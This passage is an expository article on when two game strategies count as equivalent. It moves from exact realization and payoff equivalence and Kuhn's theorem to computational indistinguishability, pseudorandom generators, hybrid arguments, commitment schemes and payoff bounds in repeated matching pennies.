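# Computational Indistinguishability as a Test of When Two Strategies Are Equivalent

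## Strategies, outcomes and exact equivalence

In cryptography, two random sources are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient procedure, given a sample from one of them, can tell which source produced it with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. In game theory, the concept serves as a test of whether two strategies are equivalent. The usual test is stricter and requires both strategies to give every outcome of the game exactly the same probability. That standard suits players with unlimited computing power. When the players' computing power is limited, it also separates strategies that none of them could tell apart, and a test based on indistinguishability can replace it.

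### Games, strategies and equilibrium

Game theorists usually draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree. In *Foundations of extensive-form games*, Farina (2024) explains the parts of the tree with a small version of poker devised by the mathematician Harold Kuhn. A dealer gives each of two players one card from a deck of three (Jack, Queen, King), so there are six equally likely deals. Each player puts an ante of one dollar into the pot. Player 1 then either checks, which means betting nothing, or bets one dollar. After a bet, Player 2 folds or calls. After a check, Player 2 checks or bets, and if Player 2 bets, Player 1 folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

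A *history* is the list of moves so far, including the dealer's. At a *terminal history* the game is over and each player receives a payoff, or utility. Kuhn's poker has thirty terminal histories, since each of the six deals allows five courses of betting. An *information set* is a set of histories that the player about to move cannot tell apart. For example, a Player 1 who holds the Queen cannot know whether Player 2 holds the Jack or the King, so the two histories belong to the same information set. Each player in Kuhn's poker has six information sets.

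A *pure strategy* is a complete plan, with one action for each of the player's information sets. Player 1 has two actions at each of six information sets and therefore 2^6 = 64 pure strategies. A player can also randomize, either by using a *mixed strategy*, which means drawing one complete plan at random before the game starts and following it, or by using a *behaviour strategy*, which means making a separate, independent random choice at each information set when play reaches it. Specifying a mixed strategy for Player 1 takes 63 numbers, while a behaviour strategy takes six.

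A *strategy profile* consists of one strategy for each player. Together with the dealer's odds it fixes the probability of every terminal history, and these probabilities make up the *outcome distribution*. A player's expected utility is the average payoff under that distribution: multiply the probability of each ending by the payoff there, and add up. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, define equilibrium with an allowance ε for small gains. Write u_i(σ) for the expected utility of player i under the profile σ, and σ_−i for the strategies of everybody else. The profile σ is an *ε-Nash equilibrium* if, for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ of that player,

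u_i(σ) ≥ u_i(σ′, σ_−i) − ε.

With ε = 0 this is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A positive ε allows gains of up to ε.

### A tree with five endings

A smaller game tree is enough for most of what follows. Bonanno (2015) works through it with numbers in *Game Theory*. Player 1 chooses a or b. Player 2, who does not see that choice, chooses c or d. If the moves were b and d, Player 1 then chooses e or f. Otherwise the game ends.

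Suppose Player 1 uses a mixed strategy that chooses the plan (a, e) with probability 1/12, (a, f) with probability 4/12, (b, e) with probability 2/12 and (b, f) with probability 5/12, while Player 2 plays c with probability 1/3 and d with probability 2/3. The third column of the table gives Player 1's contribution to each ending, which is the total probability of the plans that contain all of Player 1's moves leading to that ending. Multiplying this contribution by Player 2's probability of c or d gives the outcome distribution.

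| Ending | Moves | Player 1's contribution | Probability of the ending | Payoffs (Player 1, Player 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | a, c | 5/12 | 5/36 | 4, 4 |
| z2 | a, d | 5/12 | 10/36 | 0, 4 |
| z3 | b, c | 7/12 | 7/36 | 1.2, 4 |
| z4 | b, d, e | 2/12 | 4/36 | 1, 5 |
| z5 | b, d, f | 5/12 | 10/36 | 3, 0 |

Player 1's expected utility is about 1.73 and Player 2's is 3. The profile is far from equilibrium, because Player 1 could earn 2.4 by always playing (b, f) and Player 2 could earn 4 by always playing c. It is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium only if ε is at least 1. If Player 1 always plays a and Player 2 always plays c, both earn 4 and neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so that pair is a Nash equilibrium.

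### Realization equivalence and payoff equivalence

The strategies (a, e) and (a, f) differ only in the choice between e and f, which a player who starts with a never reaches, so no opponent can make them lead to different endings. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, call two strategies *realization-equivalent* if they lead to the same ending whatever the other players and chance do. Randomized strategies must produce the same distribution over endings whatever the other players choose.

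Equivalence can be tested without checking every choice of the others' strategies. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) defines the relation by assuming, for each ending, that everybody else makes the moves that lead there, and comparing only the probability that the player in question does so too. The third column of the table gives these probabilities, and two strategies with the same column are realization-equivalent. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (2022) proves that, in two-player games, two strategies are equivalent in this sense exactly when they prescribe the same probabilities at every history that the first can reach, whatever they prescribe elsewhere.

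*Payoff equivalence* is looser than realization equivalence. It requires only that the two strategies give every player the same payoff, whatever the opponents do. Realization-equivalent strategies are always payoff-equivalent, but payoff-equivalent strategies can lead to different endings with the same payoffs. For example, if z4 and z5 in Bonanno's tree both gave 1 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2, (b, e) and (b, f) would be payoff-equivalent but not realization-equivalent. Changing one payoff at either ending would break the payoff equivalence, whereas realization equivalence depends only on the tree and its information sets. A table of strategies and payoffs also doesn't show what each player knew when moving. Battigalli and colleagues point out that a game in which the second player sees the first move can have the same table as a game in which the two players move, in effect, at the same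 time.

Equivalence is useful because a player in a Nash equilibrium can swap one strategy for an equivalent one and the result is still a Nash equilibrium. Both relations have this property, since the swap leaves the other players' payoffs from every available deviation exactly the same.

### Kuhn's theorem

The best-known result about exact equivalence is Kuhn's 1953 theorem that, under *perfect recall*, every mixed strategy has a realization-equivalent behaviour strategy. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, quote Kuhn's explanation of perfect recall, that the rules allow each player to "remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices". Formally, all the histories in an information set must agree on which information sets the player has passed through and what the player did at each.

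The behaviour strategy's probability for an action at an information set is the total probability of the pure strategies that can reach the set and choose that action, divided by the total probability of all the pure strategies that can reach it. In Bonanno's tree, the pure strategies that begin with a have total probability 5/12, so the behaviour strategy plays a with probability 5/12 and b with probability 7/12. Only pure strategies that begin with b can reach the second decision. Of their 7/12, (b, e) accounts for 2/12, so the behaviour strategy plays e with probability 2/7 and f with probability 5/7. Multiplying the probabilities along the path to z4 gives 7/12 × 2/7 = 2/12, which matches the table, as do the results for the other endings. The denominators cancel in the same way in any tree.

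Perfect recall ensures that the share of probability is the same at every history in an information set. It has to be the same because the player cannot tell which history is the actual one. With perfect recall, all those histories contain the same past moves by the player, so the same pure strategies allow all of them and the share is well defined.

The theorem fails without perfect recall, and Bonanno gives an example with only one player. She chooses a or b, forgets which, and then chooses c or d. A mixed strategy can put probability 1/2 on (a, c) and 1/2 on (b, d), so that a never occurs with d. A behaviour strategy that plays a with probability p and c with probability q produces (a, d) with probability p(1 − q). This is zero only if p = 0, in which case (a, c) never occurs, or q = 1, in which case (b, d) never occurs. The mixed strategy correlates the two choices, and a player who has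 forgotten the first cannot reproduce that correlation by randomizing independently at the second. Kuhn also proved the converse, that a game must have perfect recall if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. According to Foo and Schipper, most textbooks omit this result.

Losing this correlation can substantially reduce a player's payoff. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between a team of two and one opponent. Nature picks a random bit and shows it to the first teammate, who publicly announces a bit. The second teammate and the opponent then both guess Nature's bit, and the team wins only if its guess is right and the opponent's is wrong. If the teammates randomize separately, the game's value to them is −1/2. If they secretly flip a coin together beforehand and agree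 that the announcement will be true on heads and false on tails, the value rises to 0. The coin helps because the announcement the opponent hears has exactly the same distribution whichever bit Nature picked. A single player who controls both teammates but forgets Nature's bit in between faces the same problem, and for that player the joint coin is a mixed strategy that no behaviour strategy can match.

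### Three comparisons

It is easy to slide from realization equivalence to weaker claims that sound much the same. Bonanno's tree keeps them apart.

Player 1's plans (b, e) and (b, f) both end at z3 against a Player 2 who always plays c, so an observer who watched a thousand rounds would find no difference between them. Against a Player 2 who plays d, they end at z4 and z5, where Player 1 earns 1 and 3 respectively. Realization equivalence is therefore a much stronger condition than equality against one fixed opponent, because it requires equality against every opponent.

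Comparing whole profiles is different again, because every player's strategy may change at once and only the final distribution counts. If Player 2 plays c, the outcome is z3 with certainty whether Player 1 plays (b, e) or (b, f), so the two profiles have the same outcome distribution. In the first profile, switching to d would raise Player 2's payoff from 4 to 5, while in the second it would lower it from 4 to 0. If Player 1's payoff at z1 were lowered from 4 to 1, the second profile would become a Nash equilibrium and the first would not. Two profiles can therefore be exactly equivalent in outcome when only one is an equilibrium, because equilibrium depends on what would happen after a deviation, and the outcome distribution contains no information about that.

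### True coins and a short seed

All of these comparisons require probabilities to be exactly equal, which seems too strict in some cases. In matching pennies, two players each pick heads or tails. One wins if the picks match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to pick by flipping a fair coin. Suppose they play T rounds, but one player flips only k coins instead of T and feeds the result, the *seed*, into a fixed procedure that expands it into T picks.

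The two ways of playing are not realization-equivalent. True coins make all 2^T sequences of picks equally likely, while the seed can produce at most 2^k of them. An opponent with enough computing power can also exploit this difference. If she knows the expansion procedure, she can list all 2^k seeds, strike out those that conflict with the picks so far, and before each round predict the side that the majority of the remaining seeds would produce. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining seeds, and the true seed always survives, so she can be wrong at most k times. With a 128-bit seed and 10,000 rounds, she loses at most 128 rounds, compared with about 5,000 against true coins.

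*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows that players with far fewer than T random bits do not have even an approximate equilibrium in this game, where the degree of approximation depends on how short of randomness they are. The result assumes opponents without computational limits. The opponent just described has to work through 2^128 seeds, which no computer could do. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that efficient players do not need so many coin flips if pseudorandom generators exist. These are procedures whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true coin flips. Computational limits also matter when players replace a sealed envelope with an encrypted message, as in the work of Halpern and colleagues, because only an unbounded reader can work out the contents.

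A weaker test of equivalence should accept the seed in place of the coins, provided that everybody who might exploit the difference has limited computing power, a condition that the exact test did not need. As with exact equivalence, swapping one strategy for the other should leave expected payoffs unchanged, but now up to an error too small to matter. Exact equivalence holds over any number of successive substitutions, whereas small discrepancies add up, so the permitted discrepancy must remain harmless after many of them. The test also cannot concern a single game, because some finite computation can try every seed of a fixed length. It has to apply to a family of games with longer and longer seeds and measure the opponent's running time against the seed length.

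## What it means that no efficient test can tell two distributions apart

In repeated matching pennies, the length of the seed set both the size of the problem and the scale for measuring an opponent's running time. Cryptographers call such a number the *security parameter*, n. An *ensemble* is a sequence of probability distributions, one for each value of n. For example, X_n could be the 2n picks a player gets by expanding an n-bit seed, and Y_n the 2n picks a player gets by flipping a coin each time. Computational indistinguishability is a relation between two ensembles.

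### Distinguishers and their advantage

A *distinguisher* is a procedure D that reads one sample and outputs 0 or 1. It might count the heads, or predict the last pick from the earlier ones and check the prediction. The outputs have no meaning of their own. What matters is how much more often D outputs 1 on one ensemble than on the other, and the absolute difference between the two probabilities is D's *advantage*:

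|Pr[D(1^n, X_n) = 1] − Pr[D(1^n, Y_n) = 1]|.

If D outputs 1 on 70% of samples from X_n and 45% of samples from Y_n, its advantage is 0.25. Suppose a fair coin selects the source and somebody guesses "X" whenever D outputs 1 and "Y" otherwise. The guess is right with probability ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.625, which is one half plus half the advantage.

D must run in *probabilistic polynomial time* (PPT), which means that it may flip coins and that its running time may not exceed some fixed power of the length of its input. D also receives 1^n, a string of n ones, so that its time limit grows with n even when the rest of its input is short. Without this string, if a game with thousand-bit keys ended in a ten-bit result, D's time limit would depend on those ten bits alone, and D could not carry out computations that the players perform easily. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*,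 explain that the extra input rules out trivial cases, in which a construction counts as secure only because D runs out of time.

Two ensembles are *computationally indistinguishable* if every PPT distinguisher has a negligible advantage between them.

### Negligible functions

A function of n is *negligible* if, for every constant c, it is smaller than 1/n^c for all sufficiently large n. The function 1/n^2 is not negligible, because it equals 1/n^c when c = 2 and is n times as large when c = 3. The function 2^-n is negligible, although a larger c may require a larger n before 2^-n stays below 1/n^c.

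| n | 1/n^2 | 1/n^10 | 2^-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 10^-10 | about 10^-3 |
| 50 | 4 × 10^-4 | about 10^-17 | about 9 × 10^-16 |
| 100 | 10^-4 | 10^-20 | about 8 × 10^-31 |
| 1,000 | 10^-6 | 10^-30 | about 9 × 10^-302 |

At n = 50, 2^-n is still larger than 1/n^10. It is smaller for every n from 59 onward, and a higher power requires a larger n.

The cutoff is set at negligible probabilities because trials can be repeated. Goldreich and Sudan (1998), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, describe a negligible event as one that nobody can observe in a feasible number of trials. At n = 100, an event of probability 1/n^2 occurs about once in 10,000 trials, while an event of probability 2^-n occurs about once in 10^30. A negligible function μ(n) also stays negligible when multiplied by a fixed power n^d, because n^d·μ(n) is below 1/n^c once μ(n) is below 1/n^(c+d). A function can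 fail to be negligible without staying large, as in Goldreich and Sudan's example of a function that equals 1 when n is even and 0 when n is odd.

### Origins in encrypted card games

The idea goes back to Robert Floyd's question of whether two people could play a fair game of poker without physical cards, for instance by telephone. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman proposed a method that used encrypted cards, but they could not prove that it hid partial information, and learning even the suit or colour of a hidden card makes the game unfair. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, therefore defined secrecy by what an adversary can guess. Take any easily computed yes-or-no property of the message, such as "the card is red", that holds with probability p ≥ ½. Anyone who always answers yes is right with probability p. The adversary has an advantage of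 ε if they can use the encrypted message to answer correctly with probability greater than p + ε.

An encryption method that always turns the same message into the same code cannot meet this standard, because the code reveals whether the message has an even number as its code. Goldwasser and Micali made encryption random, so that every message has many codes. To encrypt a single bit, their method uses a number N that is the product of two secret primes. If N = 15, a simple public calculation picks out 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 1 and 4 are squares modulo 15 (7 × 7 = 49, which leaves remainder 4), while 2 and 8 are not. A random square from this group stands for 0, and a random non-square from it stands for 1. Anyone who knows the prime factors can quickly tell squares from non-squares, but Goldwasser and Micali assumed that no efficient procedure can do so for a large N with unknown factors.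 Under that assumption, the codes for 0 and the codes for 1 are indistinguishable, even though they have no number in common.

In the same year, *Theory and application of trapdoor functions* (Yao, 1982) proposed a new information theory, about the information that a feasible computation can extract. *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* (Goldreich, 1990) credits Goldwasser and Micali with originating the notion of computational indistinguishability and Yao with stating it for any two distributions. Yao used it to define pseudorandomness, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2002).

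### One bound for every test, or a bound for each

Definitions differ in the order of the phrases "for every distinguisher" and "there is a negligible function." Halpern and colleagues put the distinguisher first, so each distinguisher D must have a negligible bound μ_D on its advantage, but the bound can differ between distinguishers. Psomas and colleagues require a single negligible function μ to bound the advantage of every distinguisher, which looks like a stronger requirement.

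The single bound μ should apply to each distinguisher only from some value of n onwards, and that value may depend on the distinguisher. The definition would be far too strong if μ had to hold for every distinguisher at every n. For any fixed n, say n = 500, someone can write a program that stores the best possible test for that n as a table and outputs 0 at every other n. The table may be enormous, but its size is fixed, so the program still counts as polynomial-time. At n = 500, its advantage is the largest that any test can reach, with or without a time limit. Since such a program exists for every n, μ would have to bound the advantage of tests with unlimited running time at every n, and the limit on running time would make no difference.

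On this reading the two definitions agree. A common bound holds for each distinguisher from some point on, and raising it at the finitely many earlier values gives a negligible bound for that distinguisher everywhere. Conversely, suppose each distinguisher has its own negligible bound. Every program is a finite text, so the PPT distinguishers can be listed as D_1, D_2, D_3, …, where D_i has bound μ_i. We can then choose increasing numbers n_1, n_2, n_3, … such that μ_1 to μ_k all lie below 1/n^k for every n ≥ n_k. Let μ(n) equal 1/n^k when n_k ≤ n < n_(k+1). The exponent keeps growing, so μ is negligible, and each μ_i lies below it from n_i onwards. *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, 2024) uses the same equivalence for circuits and traces it to Mihir Bellare's 2002 note on negligible functions.

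### Programs and circuits

Cryptographers call a PPT distinguisher *uniform* because it is one program that handles every n. A *non-uniform* distinguisher is a family of circuits, one for each n, whose size is at most a fixed power of n. The definition doesn't require a method for finding these circuits, so the circuit for n = 500 can contain facts about X_500 that would take longer than the age of the universe to discover, as long as they fit within the size limit.

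Goldreich and Meyer (1996), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, show that the choice can matter. They construct an ensemble R_n that puts all its probability on a few n-bit strings, yet no PPT program can tell it from n fair coin flips. Two strings are enough to fool a single program M. M outputs 1 on some string x with at most its average probability over all n-bit strings, and on some string y with at least that probability, so some mixture of x and y makes M output 1 with exactly the average probability. To fool t programs at once, t + 1 strings are enough, because any average of points in t-dimensional space is a weighted average of at most t + 1 of them. Goldreich and Meyer let t grow slowly with n, so that each program's advantage is exactly zero once n is large enough.

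A circuit with the t + 1 strings built in recognises them, so its advantage is close to 1. The result depends on no unproven assumption, but no polynomial-time procedure can generate R_n. Indistinguishability by circuits is the safer requirement for a game whose opponents may have prepared for one key length, perhaps with years of computation.

### Equality, statistical distance and pseudorandom generators

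The *statistical distance* between two distributions is the largest advantage that any test can reach when its running time has no limit. It equals

½ Σ_x |Pr[X_n = x] − Pr[Y_n = x]|,

and the test that outputs 1 on exactly those strings that are more likely under X_n attains it. Identical distributions have distance 0. If the distance is negligible, so is every PPT advantage. Equality therefore implies negligible statistical distance, which in turn implies computational indistinguishability.

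Equal distributions are statistically close, and statistically close distributions are computationally indistinguishable, but neither converse holds. In Goldwasser's example of distributions that are close but not equal, one is n fair coin flips, and the other halves the probability of n zeros and adds the difference to the probability of n ones. Their statistical distance is only 2^-(n+1), so given polynomially many samples, even an observer with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which distribution they came from.

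A *pseudorandom generator* gives two distributions that are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable. It is a deterministic polynomial-time procedure G whose output is longer than its input and, when the input is random, computationally indistinguishable from fair coin flips. Suppose G turns n bits into 2n bits. It has at most 2^n possible outputs, while there are 2^(2n) strings of that length, so coin flips produce a possible output of G with probability at most 2^n / 2^(2n) = 2^-n. A test that outputs 1 exactly when G could have produced the string therefore outputs 1 on every output of G and on at most a fraction 2^-n of random strings. The statistical distance is thus at least 1 − 2^-n, which for n = 128 is within 10^-38 of the maximum, 1. Yet by definition no PPT test separates the two distributions. Trying every input to G would separate them, as it did for the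 unbounded opponent in matching pennies, but it takes 2^n steps.

### The assumption behind the gap

The example assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. Goldreich proved that this assumption is necessary if both distributions must be efficiently sampleable. He showed that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if there is a pair of computationally indistinguishable ensembles that PPT procedures can sample and whose statistical distance stays above 1/n^c for some c.

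To obtain a generator from such a pair, Goldreich bundles enough independent samples to bring the statistical distance between the bundles close to 1. He then defines two new ensembles, F and D, each consisting of a random bit followed by a bundle. In F, the bundle comes from X if the bit is 0 and from Y if it is 1. In D, the bundle comes from X or Y with equal probability, independently of the bit. An unbounded observer of F could work out the bit from the bundle, so F contains almost one bit less randomness than D, but no efficient test can detect the shortfall. Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby had already shown how to turn such shortfalls into a pseudorandom generator by hashing.

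Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if *one-way functions* do. Computing such a function f takes little time, but reversing it is infeasible, meaning that every PPT procedure given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible probability of finding an input with that output. The standard candidate is multiplication of two large primes, since nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the factors. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time search could reverse any easily computed function.

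If there are no one-way functions, then for every efficiently samplable pair of distributions whose statistical distance stays above 1/n^c, some PPT test has a non-negligible advantage. The computational test would then accept almost no pairs that the statistical test rejects. Goldreich and Meyer's R_n is an exception only because no efficient procedure can generate it.

### Chains and further processing

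Like exact equality, indistinguishability is symmetric, because the advantage is an absolute difference. It is also transitive, because a distinguisher's advantage between X and Z is at most its advantage between X and Y plus its advantage between Y and Z, and the sum of two negligible functions is negligible.

Efficient processing also preserves indistinguishability. Let f be any PPT procedure. If D could tell f(X_n) from f(Y_n), then running f followed by D would be a PPT test that tells X_n from Y_n. An opponent's entire strategy can be such an f, so if her only information is a sample from one ensemble or the other, her replies are indistinguishable too. This can fail when f takes exponential time, for example when it searches through all seeds and outputs 1 if one of them fits the sample.

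Indistinguishability is not transitive over chains that are too long. For each i from 0 to 2^n, take a coin that lands heads with probability i/2^n. Neighbouring coins differ by 2^-n, which is too little for any test to detect with polynomially many tosses. With n = 20, for example, there are about a million steps, and each changes the probability of heads by about one in a million. But the first coin never lands heads and the last always does, so a single toss tells them apart.

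If the number of steps in a chain is bounded by a fixed power of n, and a single negligible function bounds an efficient test's advantage at every step, then the test cannot distinguish the two ends of the chain. Without a common bound, this can fail even for n steps. For each i, let the ensemble E_i be the constant 1 when n ≤ i and the constant 0 when n > i. E_i and E_(i+1) differ only at n = i + 1, so they are indistinguishable. Yet at any given n, a test can easily distinguish E_0 from E_n, which is n steps away, because E_0 is always 0 and E_n is always 1.

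### Many samples and the hybrid argument

A distinguisher reads one sample, whereas a player in a repeated game sees many. The *hybrid argument*, which Marcussen and colleagues credit to Goldwasser and Micali, shows that the extra samples usually do not help. Suppose a distinguisher D can tell k independent samples from X_n apart from k independent samples from Y_n with advantage δ. Let the hybrid H_i consist of i samples from X_n followed by k − i samples from Y_n. Then H_k contains only samples from X_n, H_0 contains only samples from Y_n, and consecutive hybrids differ in one position.

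Now build a test that needs only one sample. It picks i at random from 1 to k, draws i − 1 samples from X_n by itself, puts the given sample in position i, fills the remaining positions with its own samples from Y_n, and runs D on the result. If the given sample is from X_n, D reads H_i, and otherwise D reads H_(i−1). Write h_i for the probability that D outputs 1 on H_i. The new test's advantage is

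|(1/k) Σ_i (h_i − h_(i−1))| = |h_k − h_0| / k = δ/k,

since all the intermediate terms cancel. With k = 1,000 and δ = 0.2, it is 0.0002. If k is at most a fixed power of n and δ is not negligible, δ/k is not negligible either, which contradicts the indistinguishability of X and Y. The random choice of i also supplies the common bound that the ensembles E_i lacked, because one test covers all the steps.

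The construction works only if the test can produce samples from both ensembles. According to Goldreich and Sudan, it can when PPT procedures generate both ensembles, or when the distinguishers are circuits, which can have suitable samples built in. Game outcomes meet the first condition when the strategies and rules run in polynomial time, since anyone who knows them can play the game out.

Without efficient sampling, two distributions can be indistinguishable from one sample but distinguishable from two. Two draws from Goldreich and Meyer's R_n coincide far more often than two random n-bit strings do, so a program that compares two draws can distinguish R_n from the uniform distribution, which no efficient one-sample program can do. Goldreich and Sudan extend this to any number of samples. In the simplest version, each sample is a random point on a hidden line, with coordinates in a finite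 field of 2^n elements. For most lines, a given efficient program that sees one point cannot tell it from a random pair of coordinates. Two points determine the line, including its height at zero. Goldreich and Sudan choose a line whose height at zero lies in the first half of the field, so a test that computes this height from two samples almost always finds it in that half, compared with half the time for two random points. Replacing the lines with curves of degree k gives ensembles that can be efficiently distinguished with k + 1 samples but not with k.

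Where the hybrid argument applies, it gives an upper limit on a test's advantage that even the best test may not reach. Marcussen and colleagues compare a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability ½ + ε. The limit of kε for k tosses allows for reliable detection with about 1/ε tosses, but it actually takes about 1/ε^2. For ε = 0.01, that means on the order of 10,000 tosses instead of 100. In general, a test with unlimited computing power needs a number of samples proportional to 1/d^2, where d is the *Hellinger distance*, defined by d^2 = ½ Σ_x (√Pr[X_n = x] − √Pr[Y_n = x])^2. Marcussen and colleagues prove a counterpart for efficient circuits. They replace each distribution with a stand-in that efficient circuits cannot tell from the original, choose the stand-ins to be as close together as possible, and show that the distance between the stand-ins determines how many samples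 efficient circuits need.

### Fixed sizes and different machines

A definition about large n gives no guarantee for a particular key. Goldwasser notes that a function can be one-way even if reversing it on 512-bit inputs is feasible. For a fixed size, cryptographers state the time and the advantage separately. Two distributions are *(t, ε)-indistinguishable* if no test that runs in time at most t has an advantage greater than ε. Marcussen and colleagues use this form with circuit size in place of time.

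The working properties then hold with explicit losses in t or ε. If X and Y are (t, ε_1)-indistinguishable and Y and Z are (t, ε_2)-indistinguishable, then X and Z are (t, ε_1 + ε_2)-indistinguishable. Processing that takes time s reduces t to t − s. Reading k samples multiplies ε by k and reduces t by the time it takes to draw the other samples. For example, if no test of up to 2^80 steps has an advantage above 2^-40 on one sample, then no test with slightly less time has an advantage above 2^-20 (about one in a million) on 2^20 samples (about a million).

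The relation also depends on which machines may serve as tests. Goldwasser notes that tests can be limited in any other computational resource instead of time, and that limits on memory have proved useful. A large quantum computer, for example, could factor N with Shor's algorithm and then tell squares from non-squares, so it could distinguish Goldwasser and Micali's codes for 0 and 1 even if no ordinary computer could. Bindel, Brendel and Fischlin, in *Hybrid key encapsulation mechanisms and authenticated key exchange*, distinguish adversaries who have quantum computers now from adversaries who may acquire them later. The second kind can store messages today and decode them once they have a quantum computer. Whether two strategies are equivalent can therefore depend on how long the other players' records remain relevant.

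### Commitment schemes

A player in a game often has to fix a choice now and reveal it later, which physical players can do with a sealed envelope. A *commitment scheme* does the same with messages. In the version that Halpern and colleagues use, the sender feeds a bit b and some random coins into a PPT procedure, which returns a *commitment string* of n bits and a *key* of n − 1 bits. The sender transmits the string at once and the key later. The receiver applies a fixed checking procedure to the pair and obtains 0, 1 or a sign of failure. The scheme must satisfy two conditions:

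- *Hiding*: the commitment strings for 0 and the commitment strings for 1 are computationally indistinguishable ensembles.
- *Perfect binding*: the right key always yields b, and any other key yields failure.

Binding means that no string can be a commitment to both 0 and 1, so the statistical distance between the two ensembles is 1, the maximum. A shared string would need one key that opens it as 0 and another that opens it as 1. These keys would have to differ, since the checking procedure gives one answer for each pair of string and key, but binding allows only one working key per string. Perfect binding therefore rules out hiding against an unbounded receiver, so the sender's secrecy has to be computational.

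Such schemes exist if there are *one-way permutations*, which are one-way functions that rearrange the strings of each length. The standard construction uses a one-way permutation f and a *hard-core bit* h(x), which is easy to compute from x but which no PPT procedure can predict from f(x) with a non-negligible advantage over guessing. The sender picks a random x of n − 1 bits and transmits f(x), followed by b if h(x) = 0 or the opposite of b if h(x) = 1. The key is x. The commitment is binding because f(x) determines x, and hiding because the last bit looks like a coin flip to anyone who cannot predict h(x).

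## When indistinguishable outcomes give equal payoffs

Swapping one strategy for an exactly equivalent one leaves every expected payoff unchanged. If the two strategies lead to outcomes that are only computationally indistinguishable, expected payoffs can change, but the change is negligible as long as payoffs are easy to compute and don't grow too fast with n.

### The transfer theorem

Let X_n and Y_n be the outcome distributions of two strategy profiles, and let u(z) be a player's utility when the game ends in outcome z. Suppose that u always lies between 0 and 1 and that a polynomial-time procedure computes it from z. If X_n and Y_n are computationally indistinguishable, then the difference

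|E[u(X_n)] − E[u(Y_n)]|

is negligible.

The proof turns the utility function into a distinguisher. Given an outcome z, the distinguisher D computes u(z) and outputs 1 with probability u(z). If u(z) = 0.75, for example, D tosses two fair coins and outputs 1 unless both land tails. D therefore outputs 1 on X_n with probability Σ_z Pr[X_n = z]·u(z), which is the expected utility E[u(X_n)]. The same holds for Y_n, so D's advantage equals the difference in expected utility. Since D runs in polynomial time, its advantage is negligible, and so is the difference. No fixed number of fair coin tosses can produce some probabilities, such as 1/3, exactly, but n tosses approximate them to within 2^-n.

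*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) uses this randomized output because a distinguisher outputs one bit, while a utility function outputs a real number. Halpern and colleagues instead use a distinguisher that samples many outcomes and compares average payoffs. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.01 this way takes on the order of 10,000 samples, and the hybrid argument that reduces the test to one sample divides the distinguisher's advantage by 10,000. The randomized output gives an advantage of 0.01 from a single sample.

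Conversely, two ensembles are indistinguishable if their expected payoffs differ only negligibly under every efficient payoff rule, including rules that toss coins. Any efficient distinguisher D defines a rule that pays 1 when D outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. D's advantage is the difference in expected payoff under that rule, so it must be negligible. Similarly, two strategies are realization equivalent exactly when they are payoff equivalent under every assignment of payoffs to endings.

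Payoffs outside the range from 0 to 1 need rescaling. If u lies between −B and B, then (u + B)/(2B) lies between 0 and 1. Undoing the rescaling multiplies the difference by 2B, so expected utilities differ by at most 2B times the advantage. This bound is still negligible if B is at most a fixed power of n. For a fixed key length, suppose no test that runs in time t has an advantage above ε. Then expected utilities differ by at most 2Bε, provided that computing u and tossing the coins takes no longer than t.

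### Matching pennies with a generator

Suppose two players play 1,000 rounds of matching pennies for 1 point a round, and one takes all his picks from a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed. Suppose also that no test of up to 2^80 steps can distinguish the generator's output from 1,000 fair coin flips with an advantage above 2^-40. If the picks came from fair coin flips instead, the opponent's expected total would be 0 whatever she did, because nothing would help her predict the next flip. How much better can she do against the generator?

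Consider a test that reads 1,000 picks and uses them to play the whole game. It feeds the picks to the opponent's program one round at a time, notes who wins each round, then chooses one round at random and outputs 1 if the opponent won it. An opponent who finishes with s points has won (1,000 + s)/2 rounds, so the test outputs 1 with probability ½ + E[s]/2,000. With true coins this probability is ½. The test's advantage is therefore |E[s]|/2,000, and since it cannot exceed 2^-40, the opponent's expected total is at most

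2,000 × 2^-40 ≈ 1.8 × 10^-9 points.

*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* uses a similar test that always checks the same round, chosen because the expected gain there is at least the average. The bound also covers two players who both use generators. Their expected totals are within 1.8 × 10^-9 of 0, and an efficient deviation cannot raise either total above 1.8 × 10^-9, so neither player can gain more than about 3.6 × 10^-9 by deviating efficiently. In general, if one-way functions exist, efficient players need only T^δ coin flips for T rounds, for any fixed δ > 0. With δ = ½, a million rounds need 1,000 flips. For any fixed c, the average gain per round from an efficient deviation is below 1/T^c once T is large enough.

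The opponent is part of the test, so her running time counts towards the limit of 2^80 steps. If she tries all 2^128 seeds, the test that contains her is far over the limit and the assumption about the generator does not apply to it. By betting with the majority of the remaining seeds, as before, she then wins nearly every round. If a share p of those seeds agree with her bet, her expected payoff in that round is 2p − 1. She also learns something about the seed, on average

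H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

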